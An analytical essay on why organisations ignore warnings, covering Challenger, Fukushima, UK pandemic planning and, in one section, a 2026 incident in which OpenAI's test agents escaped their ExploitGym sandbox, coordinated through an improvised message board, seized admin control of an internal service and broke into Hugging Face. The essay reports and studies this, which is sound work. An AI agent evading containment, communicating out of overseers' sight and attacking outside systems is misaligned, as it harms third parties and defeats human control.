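Silence should reassure a director less when staff often keep quiet about faults. Suppose one project in ten has a serious fault, and staff raise a false alarm in 5 percent of sound projects. If staff who know of a fault speak up 90 percent of the time, a director who hears nothing can lower the estimated chance of a fault from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If they speak up only 30 percent of the time, the same silence lowers it to about 8 percent. A director who takes silence as agreement is assuming that staff speak freely, and silence can't confirm that.

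### Damage to the shuttle's O-rings

The shuttle took off using two solid-fuel boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Each booster travelled to Florida in segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, kept the burning gas inside at every joint between segments. Putty was supposed to stop the gas from reaching the first ring, and the second ring was a backup for the first.

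Tests in 1977 showed that the metal parts of the joint bent slightly apart at ignition, which could stop the second ring from sealing. Engineers at Marshall objected to the design. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup, and a few months later a senior official signed a waiver so that flights could continue.

The commission of inquiry, which the former Secretary of State William Rogers chaired, traced what inspectors found when they took the used boosters apart. These are the main episodes:

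| Launch | What inspectors found | How engineers and managers took it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a first ring by about a twentieth of an inch. | A local problem with the putty |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded first rings in two joints. | Acceptable, since a ring could lose more and still seal |
| January 1985, rings at 53°F (12°C) | Soot had passed the first ring in two joints. | Cold had made this more likely, but the risk was acceptable. |
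| April 1985 | In a joint near the nozzle, the first ring never sealed and gas eroded the second. | A formal restriction on launches, which the booster manager waived each time |
| October 1985, rings at 75°F (24°C) | Gas had again passed first rings. | Within the range of earlier flights |

In 1981 engineers and managers treated any erosion as an anomaly. By the end of 1985 they expected some erosion and accepted gas getting past the first ring. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance of a departure from safety norms the normalisation of deviance. Those involved did not feel they were lowering standards, because after each flight they calculated how much more damage a ring could take. When gas eroded a ring by only a third of the depth at which rings failed in tests, for example, officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any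 erosion meant something was happening that nobody understood.

The safe return of every crew was only weak evidence that the calculations were right. If one launch in 25 ended in disaster, 24 safe launches in a row would still happen about 38 percent of the time. Someone who initially considered a risk of 1 in 25 and a risk of 1 in 1,000 equally likely should, after 24 safe launches, still give the higher risk a 28 percent chance.

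Some people never accepted the damage, including Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had examined the sooty joints from the January 1985 flight. That July he wrote to the company's vice-president of engineering, warning that Thiokol could lose a flight and its crew unless it made the seals a priority. Thiokol set up a team to redesign them, and in October one member opened a memo with the word "HELP!" because the team could not get the people and equipment it needed. An August 1985 briefing to NASA headquarters recommended speeding up the redesign but concluded that the shuttle could safely keep flying in the meantime.

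### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Challenger was due to launch on the morning of 28 January 1986, and forecasters expected the temperature in Florida to fall to about 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The evening before the launch, 34 engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold by telephone. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued that the cold would make the rubber rings too stiff to close the gap in the fraction of a second available. Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, their temperature at the coldest launch so far. Thiokol expected them to be just below 30°F the next morning.

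Marshall's managers attacked the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, said that NASA had no minimum temperature for the rings and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

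Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson went through their case again and gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch, without asking the engineers to vote. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay after the decision, without success.

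NASA required its managers to report certain problems to the officials who gave final permission to launch. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided that they did not have to report Thiokol's objection, because Thiokol had withdrawn it and the launch broke no formal temperature limit for the rings. The officials therefore approved the launch without hearing about the argument. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have approved it if they had known all the facts. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

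### What the engineers could and could not show

Thiokol's engineers had some good evidence that the booster joints sealed less well in the cold. In laboratory tests, an O-ring at 100°F kept contact with a metal surface as the surface moved away, and a ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds. A ring at 50°F had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. The coldest flight had also left the worst soot in these joints.

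But the engineers' case had gaps. Gas had also passed the rings at 75°F, and small-scale gas tests at 30°F had produced no leak. The 53°F limit came from the coldest previous launch, and nobody could calculate what would happen at 29°F. Boisjoly could say only that conditions were moving away from what he called "goodness".

The charts Thiokol sent that night gave temperatures for only a few launches and left out the flights without damage. According to figures the Rogers Commission later published, all four launches with rings at 63°F or colder had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 19 warmer launches whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 250. Without the launch two weeks before the disaster, which Thiokol's charts did not cover, the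 chance is about 1 in 77. Neither figure is the probability of losing a shuttle at 29°F. Engineers had also raised the pressure of a leak test over the same years, which probably caused some of the damage. But a complete chart would have made it much harder to call the evidence inconclusive.

This criticism of the charts is easy to make in hindsight, and Boisjoly resisted it. In a 2002 article, he and three co-authors replied that the engineers did not have ring temperatures for all the flights and could not have compiled them in an evening. If so, part of the failure happened months earlier, when nobody made compiling them a high priority.

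The burden of proof had also shifted. A contractor normally had to convince NASA that a launch was safe, but Lund and Boisjoly both testified that on this night Thiokol had to prove it was unsafe. The formula for the action threshold shows how much this matters. Suppose that losing the shuttle and its crew would be 1,000 times as bad as a day's delay, and that waiting for warmer weather would remove all the extra risk from the cold. The delay is then worthwhile if the cold adds more than a tenth of a percentage point to the risk. The engineers' evidence easily justified a concern of that size, but it fell far short of proving that the seals would fail. Mulloy had a point that a permanent 53°F limit would be expensive and needed better data, but NASA could have postponed one launch without settling that question.

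### Whether the managers knowingly gambled

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argues that NASA managers followed the rules closely before the disaster. She rejects the common explanation that they were what sociologists call amoral calculators, who knew the danger and accepted it to keep to the schedule. She had expected to find misconduct, partly because NASA had repeatedly waived its own safety requirements, but she found that the waivers were an official procedure, with reviews and signatures. Each time damage appeared, engineers and managers acknowledged it, analysed it and formally accepted the risk, and the next flight then seemed to confirm their judgement.

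Vaughan also explains why the damage alarmed so few people. The signals were mixed, since flights with damage alternated with flights without any. Some signals were weak at the time, such as the effect of cold, which had apparently mattered on one unusual night. Others became routine because inspectors reported them so often. NASA resembled the analyst who judges ten reports one at a time, except that each time it accepted the damage, that decision also became a precedent for the next.

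Vaughan's evidence about the night itself is more open to dispute. Managers had already postponed this flight several times, and Hardy would not overrule the contractor, which suggests they were not determined to launch whatever the risk. They also had far more to lose from a disaster than from another postponement, but people may still take a risk if they think a disaster is very unlikely, so the size of the possible loss doesn't show what they believed. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. Many of the people whose testimony Vaughan used also had good reason to describe their beliefs as sincere.

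Pressure may explain why managers accepted uncertain data as a reason to launch but rejected equally uncertain data as a reason to wait, even if they were sincere and none of them believed they were risking lives. Vaughan's account is strongest for the years before the teleconference, when the same people accepted more and more damage in calm reviews with no launch due the next morning. If she is right about those years, punishing managers for recklessness would do little to prevent another disaster, because their successors would also think they were being careful.

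### The signals before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself.) The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI published its own account on 26 August. It gives the following sequence:

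| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. | The account mentions no response. |
| 27 June | After an automated alert, responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and to a message board that agents were using. | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
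| 5–6 July | After a second alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. | They took the service offline and made repairs. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 11–13 July | Staff did not know that agents were breaking into Hugging Face. | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach by an unknown attacker. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. |
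| 19–20 July | After a third alert, responders found evidence that OpenAI's own agents were involved. | They informed Hugging Face and began to contain the agents. |

Responders knew about the message board on 27 June. Yet according to OpenAI, neither its existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on 5 and 6 July. So the people whose job was to judge what the board meant did not know about it, although some staff had known for more than a week and others for about six weeks. This fits structural secrecy well. But it is the company's own description, and a company under investigation has reason to prefer a story in which information never reached leaders to one in which they disregarded it.

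The account of those weeks leaves out whether the team in May told anyone, whether the on-call staff in June knew what that team had seen, and why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. They may have had an innocent explanation, since signs of hacking are less surprising during a test of hacking, just as troop movements are less surprising during a military exercise. OpenAI believes that no group of AI agents had attacked anyone without authorisation before, so the staff had no precedent for what came next. But little is lost by stopping a test run, and unauthorised internet access was one of the things the test environment was meant to control.

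Stopping that run might not have prevented the breach. The responders in early July treated the problem as a fault in one piece of software, and within two days of their repairs agents had found another way onto the internet. The strategic conclusion would have been that the agents were working together to get past their restrictions, so OpenAI should suspend all such tests until it could watch and contain the agents. OpenAI's account does not mention anyone who proposed this before 19 July, which suggests that the conclusion was missed rather than ignored.

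OpenAI concedes in the introduction to its account that, in hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Press reports have made this claim stronger. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* replaces "could have" with "should have", and The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, changes "an earlier response" to prevention. The Next Web also states that OpenAI "knew in late May" about the agents' internet access. A team at OpenAI knew, but it matters more whether anyone with authority over the tests had been told, and the published record does not show this.

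Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* has stronger support for its claim that the company failed to act on several signs, although the repairs in early July were a partial response to one of them. No independent investigator has published a check of the May and June events. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour for OpenAI, but the company asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

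### What staff and outsiders told reporters

The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published in late September 2026, reports that two employees emailed senior executives months before the breach, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. According to the employees, no new security measures followed.

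This is stronger evidence than a recollection because the reporters saw messages, but the employees are unnamed and readers can't see the full exchange. The newspaper discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The New York Times does not connect the emails with what the internal team saw in May or with the alert in June, so the two accounts could both be true. If they are, OpenAI failed twice, because specific observations did not reach the leaders who needed them and executives who received a general warning about monitoring chose the schedule instead. Better monitoring might have made the specific observations known sooner, so the second failure may have made the first more likely.

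Reuters reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and were probing the site by 13 May. Other researchers who reviewed the evidence agreed that the activity resembled a search for weaknesses but saw no sign that it led to a breach at that time. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had told Hugging Face about the new findings. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks that catching this behaviour in May could have prevented the July breach. That is plausible, but he found the evidence after the breach, when he knew which company's name to look for.

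Two later disputes concern whether OpenAI discouraged staff from speaking. According to a Reuters report relayed by Fortune (2026), unnamed OpenAI employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about an earlier incident in which agents hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, which leaves open whether others did. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. They denied wrongdoing in an open letter and wrote that such dismissals were making colleagues "afraid to speak". One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with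 METR, which had been his job. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach.

Neither outsiders nor most of OpenAI's staff can tell who is right about the dismissals, but the staff have to decide whether to report the next problem. If they don't know which conduct led to a dismissal, the cautious choice is to avoid anything that might have, including reporting a problem. Firing people for a legitimate reason can therefore still suppress warnings if the company doesn't explain the reason.

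### Whether AI developers show the same four mechanisms

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the organisations building advanced AI are prone to the same kind of drift as NASA. It describes four mechanisms. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof to those urging caution. Past success gives false assurance, structural secrecy keeps information from decision-makers, and independent oversight weakens as regulators and companies grow closer. The paper's three cases are Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf, and managers at the regulator overruled their own engineers.

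Of these mechanisms, structural secrecy has the best support in the OpenAI record, because OpenAI itself says that leaders did not know what responders had found. The evidence for production pressure is direct but comes from a single report, in The New York Times, of the executives' reply. OpenAI has since delayed releases and paused training, so schedules do not always take priority, at least after a public disaster.

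Evidence of false assurance from past success is harder to find. Agents had reached the internet in May without obvious harm, and staff might have concluded that such episodes were tolerable, but nothing published shows that anyone did. NASA accepted O-ring damage through more than four years of formal reviews, while the warning signs at OpenAI appeared over about six weeks, and the company's account contains only one explicit decision to carry on despite them. That decision, made by on-call staff, may have been an ordinary misjudgement. An investigator could call it normalisation only after finding earlier escapes that staff had noticed, discussed and accepted.

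Barkett and colleagues suggest that the erosion of oversight is perhaps the most advanced of the four, but they also describe the governance of AI as embryonic. It would be more accurate to say that independent oversight of AI has never been strong, while aviation had stronger oversight that later eroded. The remedy is therefore different. A regulator that has grown too friendly with the industry needs distance from it, whereas a new one first needs staff, access and legal powers. Access was limited in METR and Redwood's review, because the company under review chose which days they would study.

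Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigators did so because all three had ended in disaster. They accept that such cases show how drift works and not how often it ends in failure. The sample also can't show that drift makes disasters more likely. If 90 percent of all organisations with dangerous technology showed these four mechanisms, there would be a 73 percent chance that three randomly chosen organisations all showed them, whether or not the mechanisms did any harm. The mechanisms may be very common. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found such dynamics in every industry it covered, including oil, healthcare and railways. They take this as a sign that the problem is general, but the more widespread drift is, the less its presence helps to predict which organisation is heading for a disaster.

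The O-rings were among hundreds of shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and NASA managers accepted imperfections in many of them. Nearly all of those decisions caused no accident. An exception was the foam that broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle on flight after flight. Managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem, and in 2003 it destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. That accident suggests that drift is a real danger and that an organisation can repeat it even after a famous inquiry has explained it. But a safety officer who had raised equal alarm about every accepted imperfection would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

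Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence is also consistent with AI developers learning and adapting under difficult conditions, rather than drifting. They propose telling the two apart by studying how companies revise their published safety policies. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety, and the limits on dangerous capabilities should become clearer or stricter. If they are drifting, revisions should follow competitors' moves, and the wording should become more permissive.

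This test is fair in principle, and it does not require waiting for a disaster. It will be hard to apply to 2026, when several developers disclosed attacks by their own agents while racing to release new models, so almost any policy revision came soon after both a safety incident and a rival's launch. Published policies are also a poor guide to what staff do when an alert arrives. A better record would be the alerts themselves and the reasons staff gave for continuing or stopping, including all the cases where nothing went wrong, but only the companies have those files.

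## Incentives to postpone action

An executive can believe a warning and still gain by waiting. A precaution costs money this year, while the disaster it would prevent may not happen until someone else has the job. An organisation can therefore go unprotected even when nobody misreads or hides the evidence.

### A manager who leaves after three years

Suppose a factory has a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost it 100 units. A one-time precaution costing 1 unit would eliminate the risk. The manager expects to stay for three years. The precaution would come out of the manager's budget and count fully against their results, but they would personally bear only a tenth of the damage from an accident, through a lost bonus or a damaged reputation.

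The chance of an accident within three years is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 percent. The manager's share of the damage is 10 units, so their expected loss is about 0.6 units. The precaution costs one unit, so the manager does better by waiting. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one accident is about 45 percent, and the factory's expected loss from the first accident alone is about 45 units. Ten successive managers could each do this calculation correctly and still leave the factory exposed to a risk that the precaution would have prevented.

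Better information may not help. If an engineer proved that the yearly risk was 3 percent instead of 2, the manager's expected loss would rise only to about 0.9 units. For the factory, the action threshold is 1 percent over the period, but for the manager it is 10 percent, and any estimate that falls between the two leaves them in disagreement. Changing the manager's situation can do more:

| Situation | Expected loss the manager avoids by acting | Cost to the manager | Better choice for the manager |
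|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.6 | 1 | Wait |
| The manager stays six years | 1.1 | 1 | Act |
| The manager bears a fifth of the damage | 1.2 | 1 | Act |
| The manager bears only a tenth of the cost | 0.6 | 0.1 | Act |
| The precaution takes two years to install | 0.2 | 1 | Wait |

Judging by the fourth row, the cheapest remedy is to pay for precautions from a central budget. The situation in the last row is common because flood defences and new buildings take years to complete, so a manager who starts such a project may pay the full cost but get little of the protection.

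Promotion can make this worse. About 94 of every 100 managers who skip the precaution will leave without an accident, and their accounts will look slightly better than those of managers who paid for it. A board that promotes people on three years of results will mostly reward managers who skipped it.

The example leaves out that real managers also care whether their workers die. That concern could easily outweigh a bonus, but it weighs less when the victims can't be identified in advance and the accident would probably happen under a successor.

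### Votes for disaster relief and for preparedness

Politicians also hold office for a few years, and how much of a loss they bear depends largely on voters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether Americans reward a president's party for preparing for natural disasters. They used county records of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, along with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. They also included damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and similar events. Relief was mostly direct payments after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood control works, emergency training and hurricane planning.

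Healy and Malhotra looked at changes within each county over time, because frequently flooded counties differ from others in many ways that would make a simple comparison misleading. They adjusted for anything that helped or hurt the president's party nationwide in a given year, for the damage, and for the party's previous vote in the county.

Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. The estimated effect of preparedness was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Noisy data are unlikely to fully explain this difference, because the top of the 95 percent range for preparedness, calculated from the standard errors, is only about 15 percent of the estimated effect of relief.

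They also estimated that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending reduced damage in the next election cycle by about 0.1 percent. Because damage was far larger than preparedness spending, this comes to $7.37 of damage avoided for each extra dollar. To include later years, they assumed that defences lose 6 percent of their value annually and discounted future savings at 4 percent, which gave a total of about $15 per dollar.

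The statistical uncertainty in the effect on damage alone gives that famous figure a range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably save less, because governments tend to build the most urgent defences first. Still, even the bottom of the range is a good return. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

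Healy and Malhotra calculate that spending another dollar per person on preparedness in the 2000 election cycle, about $291 million, would have brought a net gain of about $4 billion. A president who spent the same sum on relief could have expected about 11,000 extra votes, based on their estimate of $27,000 per vote. In an electorate of 100 million, the lost votes seem too few to explain such neglect on their own, although relief to a closely divided state could matter more.

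Some evidence suggests that presidents respond to this incentive. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party received more disaster relief, even after accounting for damage, but preparedness spending showed no such pattern.

### Why voters might not reward prevention

Several of Healy and Malhotra's tests count against the idea that voters are short-sighted about time, despite the word "myopic" in the paper's title. Spending in the year before an election had much the same effect on votes as spending over three years. Voters also gave no credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is a poor explanation for why preparedness goes unrewarded. Larger projects did not earn more votes either. The recipient did matter, as voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals and ignored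 relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness serves shared purposes, since a levee protects a whole town.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the claim that voters don't want prevention. In a 2021 survey, the researchers explained the difference between prevention and relief to 2,932 American adults and asked which the government should put first. Sixty-nine percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Another 2,104 people gave similar answers in 2023, when fewer were thinking about Covid.

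Respondents also judged a hypothetical governor seeking re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to increase disaster spending, or refused to. Raising spending on prevention helped the governor about 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief.

The survey and election results can both be true, although they seem to conflict. The survey told people what the governor had done about prevention, which few voters would know in a real election. Voters are more likely to notice relief, which arrives as a cheque, often with reporters nearby. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters would reward prevention if they heard about it. The surveys are weaker evidence of how people would vote, because disasters compete with every other issue in an election and the samples were not random.

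To check against real votes, Gilens and colleagues examined 11 state referendums that dealt only with preparing for disasters, all put on the ballot by legislatures. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all referendums that legislatures put on the ballot. This is encouraging, but if one more had failed, the figure would have been 73 percent, and some of the votes took place soon after a disaster. For example, California's $4.1 billion flood defence measure passed the year after Hurricane Katrina.

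Voters may also doubt that prevention works. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023) reports an experiment in southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year. Participants chose between hypothetical parliamentary candidates whose preparedness and relief efforts, and the success of those efforts, varied at random. They rewarded relief efforts more than preparedness efforts, but they valued preparedness about as highly as relief when they learned that it had worked. After seeing several examples of success, they were more willing to reward the effort itself. Hartmann also describes a study of droughts in Brazil in which voters rewarded the president's party for both kinds of spending, though more strongly for relief. The complete indifference to preparedness spending that Healy and Malhotra found may therefore not hold everywhere.

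Even perfectly rational voters might discourage prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters cannot see politicians' motives. A politician might build a dam because the town needs it or because a friend owns the construction company. Voters who can't tell the difference have reason to distrust spending on prevention, and they may re-elect politicians they know spend too little on it.

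Politicians have the same weak incentive to act in all these accounts, but the remedies differ. If voters don't hear about prevention, publicity should help. A federal programme in the late 1990s gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for well-publicised local preparations, and the Democratic vote then rose 1.9 points more in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because these communities may have differed in other ways. Legislators may not try publicity if they misjudge their voters. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness.

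### The 2008 tsunami calculation at Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) operated the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The 1966 design of the first reactor allowed for a sea level of 3.1 metres, based on the tsunami from a 1960 earthquake in Chile. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunamis. TEPCO applied it and raised its defences to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International.

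In July 2002 a government earthquake research body published a long-term assessment that a large tsunami could begin off Fukushima, although none had been recorded starting there. In 2008 TEPCO estimated how high a tsunami would be if an earthquake like the one that struck further north in 1896 occurred off Fukushima. The estimates ranged from 8.4 to 15.7 metres, as Japan Press Weekly reports. The highest was nearly three times what the plant could withstand.

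In June 2008 employees showed the figures to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, according to Asahi Asia & Japan Watch's *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008*. TEPCO then asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review the methods for modelling tsunamis, and searched for sediment left by a great tsunami in 869. In June 2009 the tsunami expert Yukinobu Okamura told a government panel on nuclear safety that it was unacceptable to leave that tsunami out. TEPCO gave the regulator its 2008 results on 7 March 2011, at a meeting of about half an hour. Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the defences. The water destroyed key cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

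Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* sets out the company's defence that the 2008 figures came from a trial that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". This is a fair point about the calculation, because TEPCO had moved an earthquake in its model to a place where none like it was on record, to see what would happen. The company's later fieldwork also gave some reassurance, as it found no sediment from the 869 tsunami in the south of Fukushima Prefecture.

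TEPCO had acted in 2002, when its profession's accepted method called for higher defences, and in 2008 it asked the same profession whether the method should change. The record doesn't show that its managers privately believed in the danger and hoped to retire before it arrived. Waiting for professional approval is a defensible rule, but it is also convenient, because the review takes years and nobody has to spend much in the meantime.

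### When further study is a form of delay

Studying a hazard before acting on it risks losses even if the research is free, because the hazard remains during the study. Suppose experts think a hazard is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If it is real, it has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a loss of 1,000 units. Permanent protection costs 20 units, and a three-year study would determine whether the hazard is real.

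| Policy | Expected cost | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Build permanent protection now | 20 | The full cost, whether or not the hazard is real |
| Study first, and build if the hazard is real | About 25 | 10 for protection and 15 for the risk during the study |
| Study with temporary protection that costs 2 and averts 80 percent of the loss | About 15 | 2 for temporary protection, 10 for permanent protection and 3 for the remaining risk |

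The study is worth doing here because it has an even chance of saving 20 units, but only if somebody reduces the risk while it continues. Without that temporary protection, the organisation would do better to build immediately, even though it would never learn whether building was necessary.

An executive with three years left in the job may prefer the middle policy, although it is the worst for the organisation, because it moves the large expense to a successor and leaves a record of having taken the matter seriously. Commissioning a study doesn't reveal the executive's motive, since a careful person would often commission one too. The steps the organisation took to protect itself in the meantime are better evidence, as is whether it had said what result would make it act.

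At Fukushima, temporary protection might have meant sealing vital rooms against water or placing an emergency power source on higher ground. AFP's *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned* (2025) reports that shareholders who sued the executives proposed the emergency power source. Either measure would have cost far less than closing the plant and would not have required knowing exactly how high the water would come.

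### What the Japanese courts decided

Courts in Japan have disagreed about whether TEPCO's managers should have foreseen the tsunami, and about whether anyone could have prevented the accident:

| Date | Court | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Criminal charges against three former executives | Acquitted |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Residents' claims against the state | State not liable |
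| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Shareholders' claim against former executives | Four must pay the company 13.3 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Appeal in the criminal case | Acquittals upheld |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Final appeal in the criminal case | Two acquittals final (the third man had died) |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Appeal in the shareholders' case | Order to pay cancelled |

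In the criminal case, the judge held in 2019 that the executives could not have foreseen such a tsunami (World Nuclear News, *Court clears three former Tepco executives*). The Supreme Court agreed in 2025 (Newsday). In the shareholders' case, the district court found that the executives had known of the risk and failed to heed the experts' long-term predictions. IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* (2025) describes that as the only ruling to hold them liable. The high court reversed it, finding that the predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate measures (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). The shareholders said they would appeal.

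Some of these rulings conflict less than they seem, because the courts considered different precautions. *The TEPCO Shareholders' Lawsuit*, by CNIC, a group that opposes nuclear power, points out that the 2019 court asked whether the government's long-term assessment was reliable enough to justify halting the reactors. The court made no finding on lesser measures. Halting a large power plant costs far more than fitting a watertight door, so a judge could reasonably find that the 2008 figures justified the door but not a shutdown. The two rulings in the shareholders' case can't be reconciled this way, because the high court rejected the same claim that the lower court had accepted.

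The Supreme Court's ruling on the state's liability depended mainly on whether the accident was avoidable. Three of the four high courts that had heard such claims had found against the state. According to JAIF, an industry body, the Supreme Court accepted that the calculation based on the long-term assessment was reasonable, but thought the accident could well have happened anyway. CNIC's *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees* explains the court's reasoning that the state would have required a sea wall to the south, where the calculation had the largest waves arriving, but the real tsunami was larger and came from a different direction. The majority did not clearly decide whether the tsunami was foreseeable. Judge Miura wrote in a minority opinion that the assessment was a reliable basis for precautions.

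The argument about direction is a good one for sea walls. A wall also takes years to build, so one that TEPCO ordered in 2008 might not have been ready. But the direction argument is weak for a generator on a hill, which works whichever way the water comes. Fukushima passes the first two tests of a failure to use an insight, because the information existed and reached a senior manager. The case that it passes the other two is weak if the precaution is closing the plant, doubtful if it is a wall, and fairly strong if it is cheap protection of the power supply.

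Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are very unlikely but extremely damaging. Personal liability can increase a manager's share of the loss, but only up to what the manager owns. Someone with a fortune of a billion yen could pay less than a hundredth of 1 percent of a 13.3 trillion yen loss. The threat of ruin may still make managers more careful, but it is no greater for an accident that costs the public thirteen trillion yen than for one that costs two billion.

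### Exercise Cygnus and the pandemic of 2020

Malhotra later applied the 2009 findings to disease, arguing in Good Authority that the United States was poorly equipped for a pandemic partly because voters don't reward politicians for preparing. The British government had gone further than most by testing its plans and recording what was missing.

In October 2016, more than 900 people from ministries, health services and local bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the height of a severe influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the UK's plans and capability were not sufficient for the extreme demands of such a pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. The government created a board in 2017 to oversee work on these lessons.

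The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, found in its first report in July 2024 that the government had not finished acting on most of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 pandemic drill, when Covid-19 arrived. The national pandemic strategy had not been updated since 2011, and plans to expand social care so that it could take patients from crowded hospitals were incomplete. Officials had finished a draft emergency law, much of which went into the Coronavirus Act of 2020. But the board overseeing this work did not meet for about a year from November 2018, because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

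Moving the staff could have been the right choice in any single year, because a departure without a deal had a date and looked quite likely, whereas a pandemic might not come for decades. But some visible problem with a date nearly always exists, so officials who repeat this reasoning every year will never finish preparing for a danger without one. The government could have limited the harm by setting a return date when it moved the staff.

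A second defence is that the plan was for influenza, not a coronavirus. The Inquiry largely agreed on the facts and said that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so it was mainly about coping with the sick and the dead. This helps to explain why Britain had no system for mass testing and contact tracing. But earlier in 2016 officials had held a smaller exercise, called Alice, on an outbreak of the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome. It raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. A shortage of social care would also matter in a pandemic of almost any respiratory virus.

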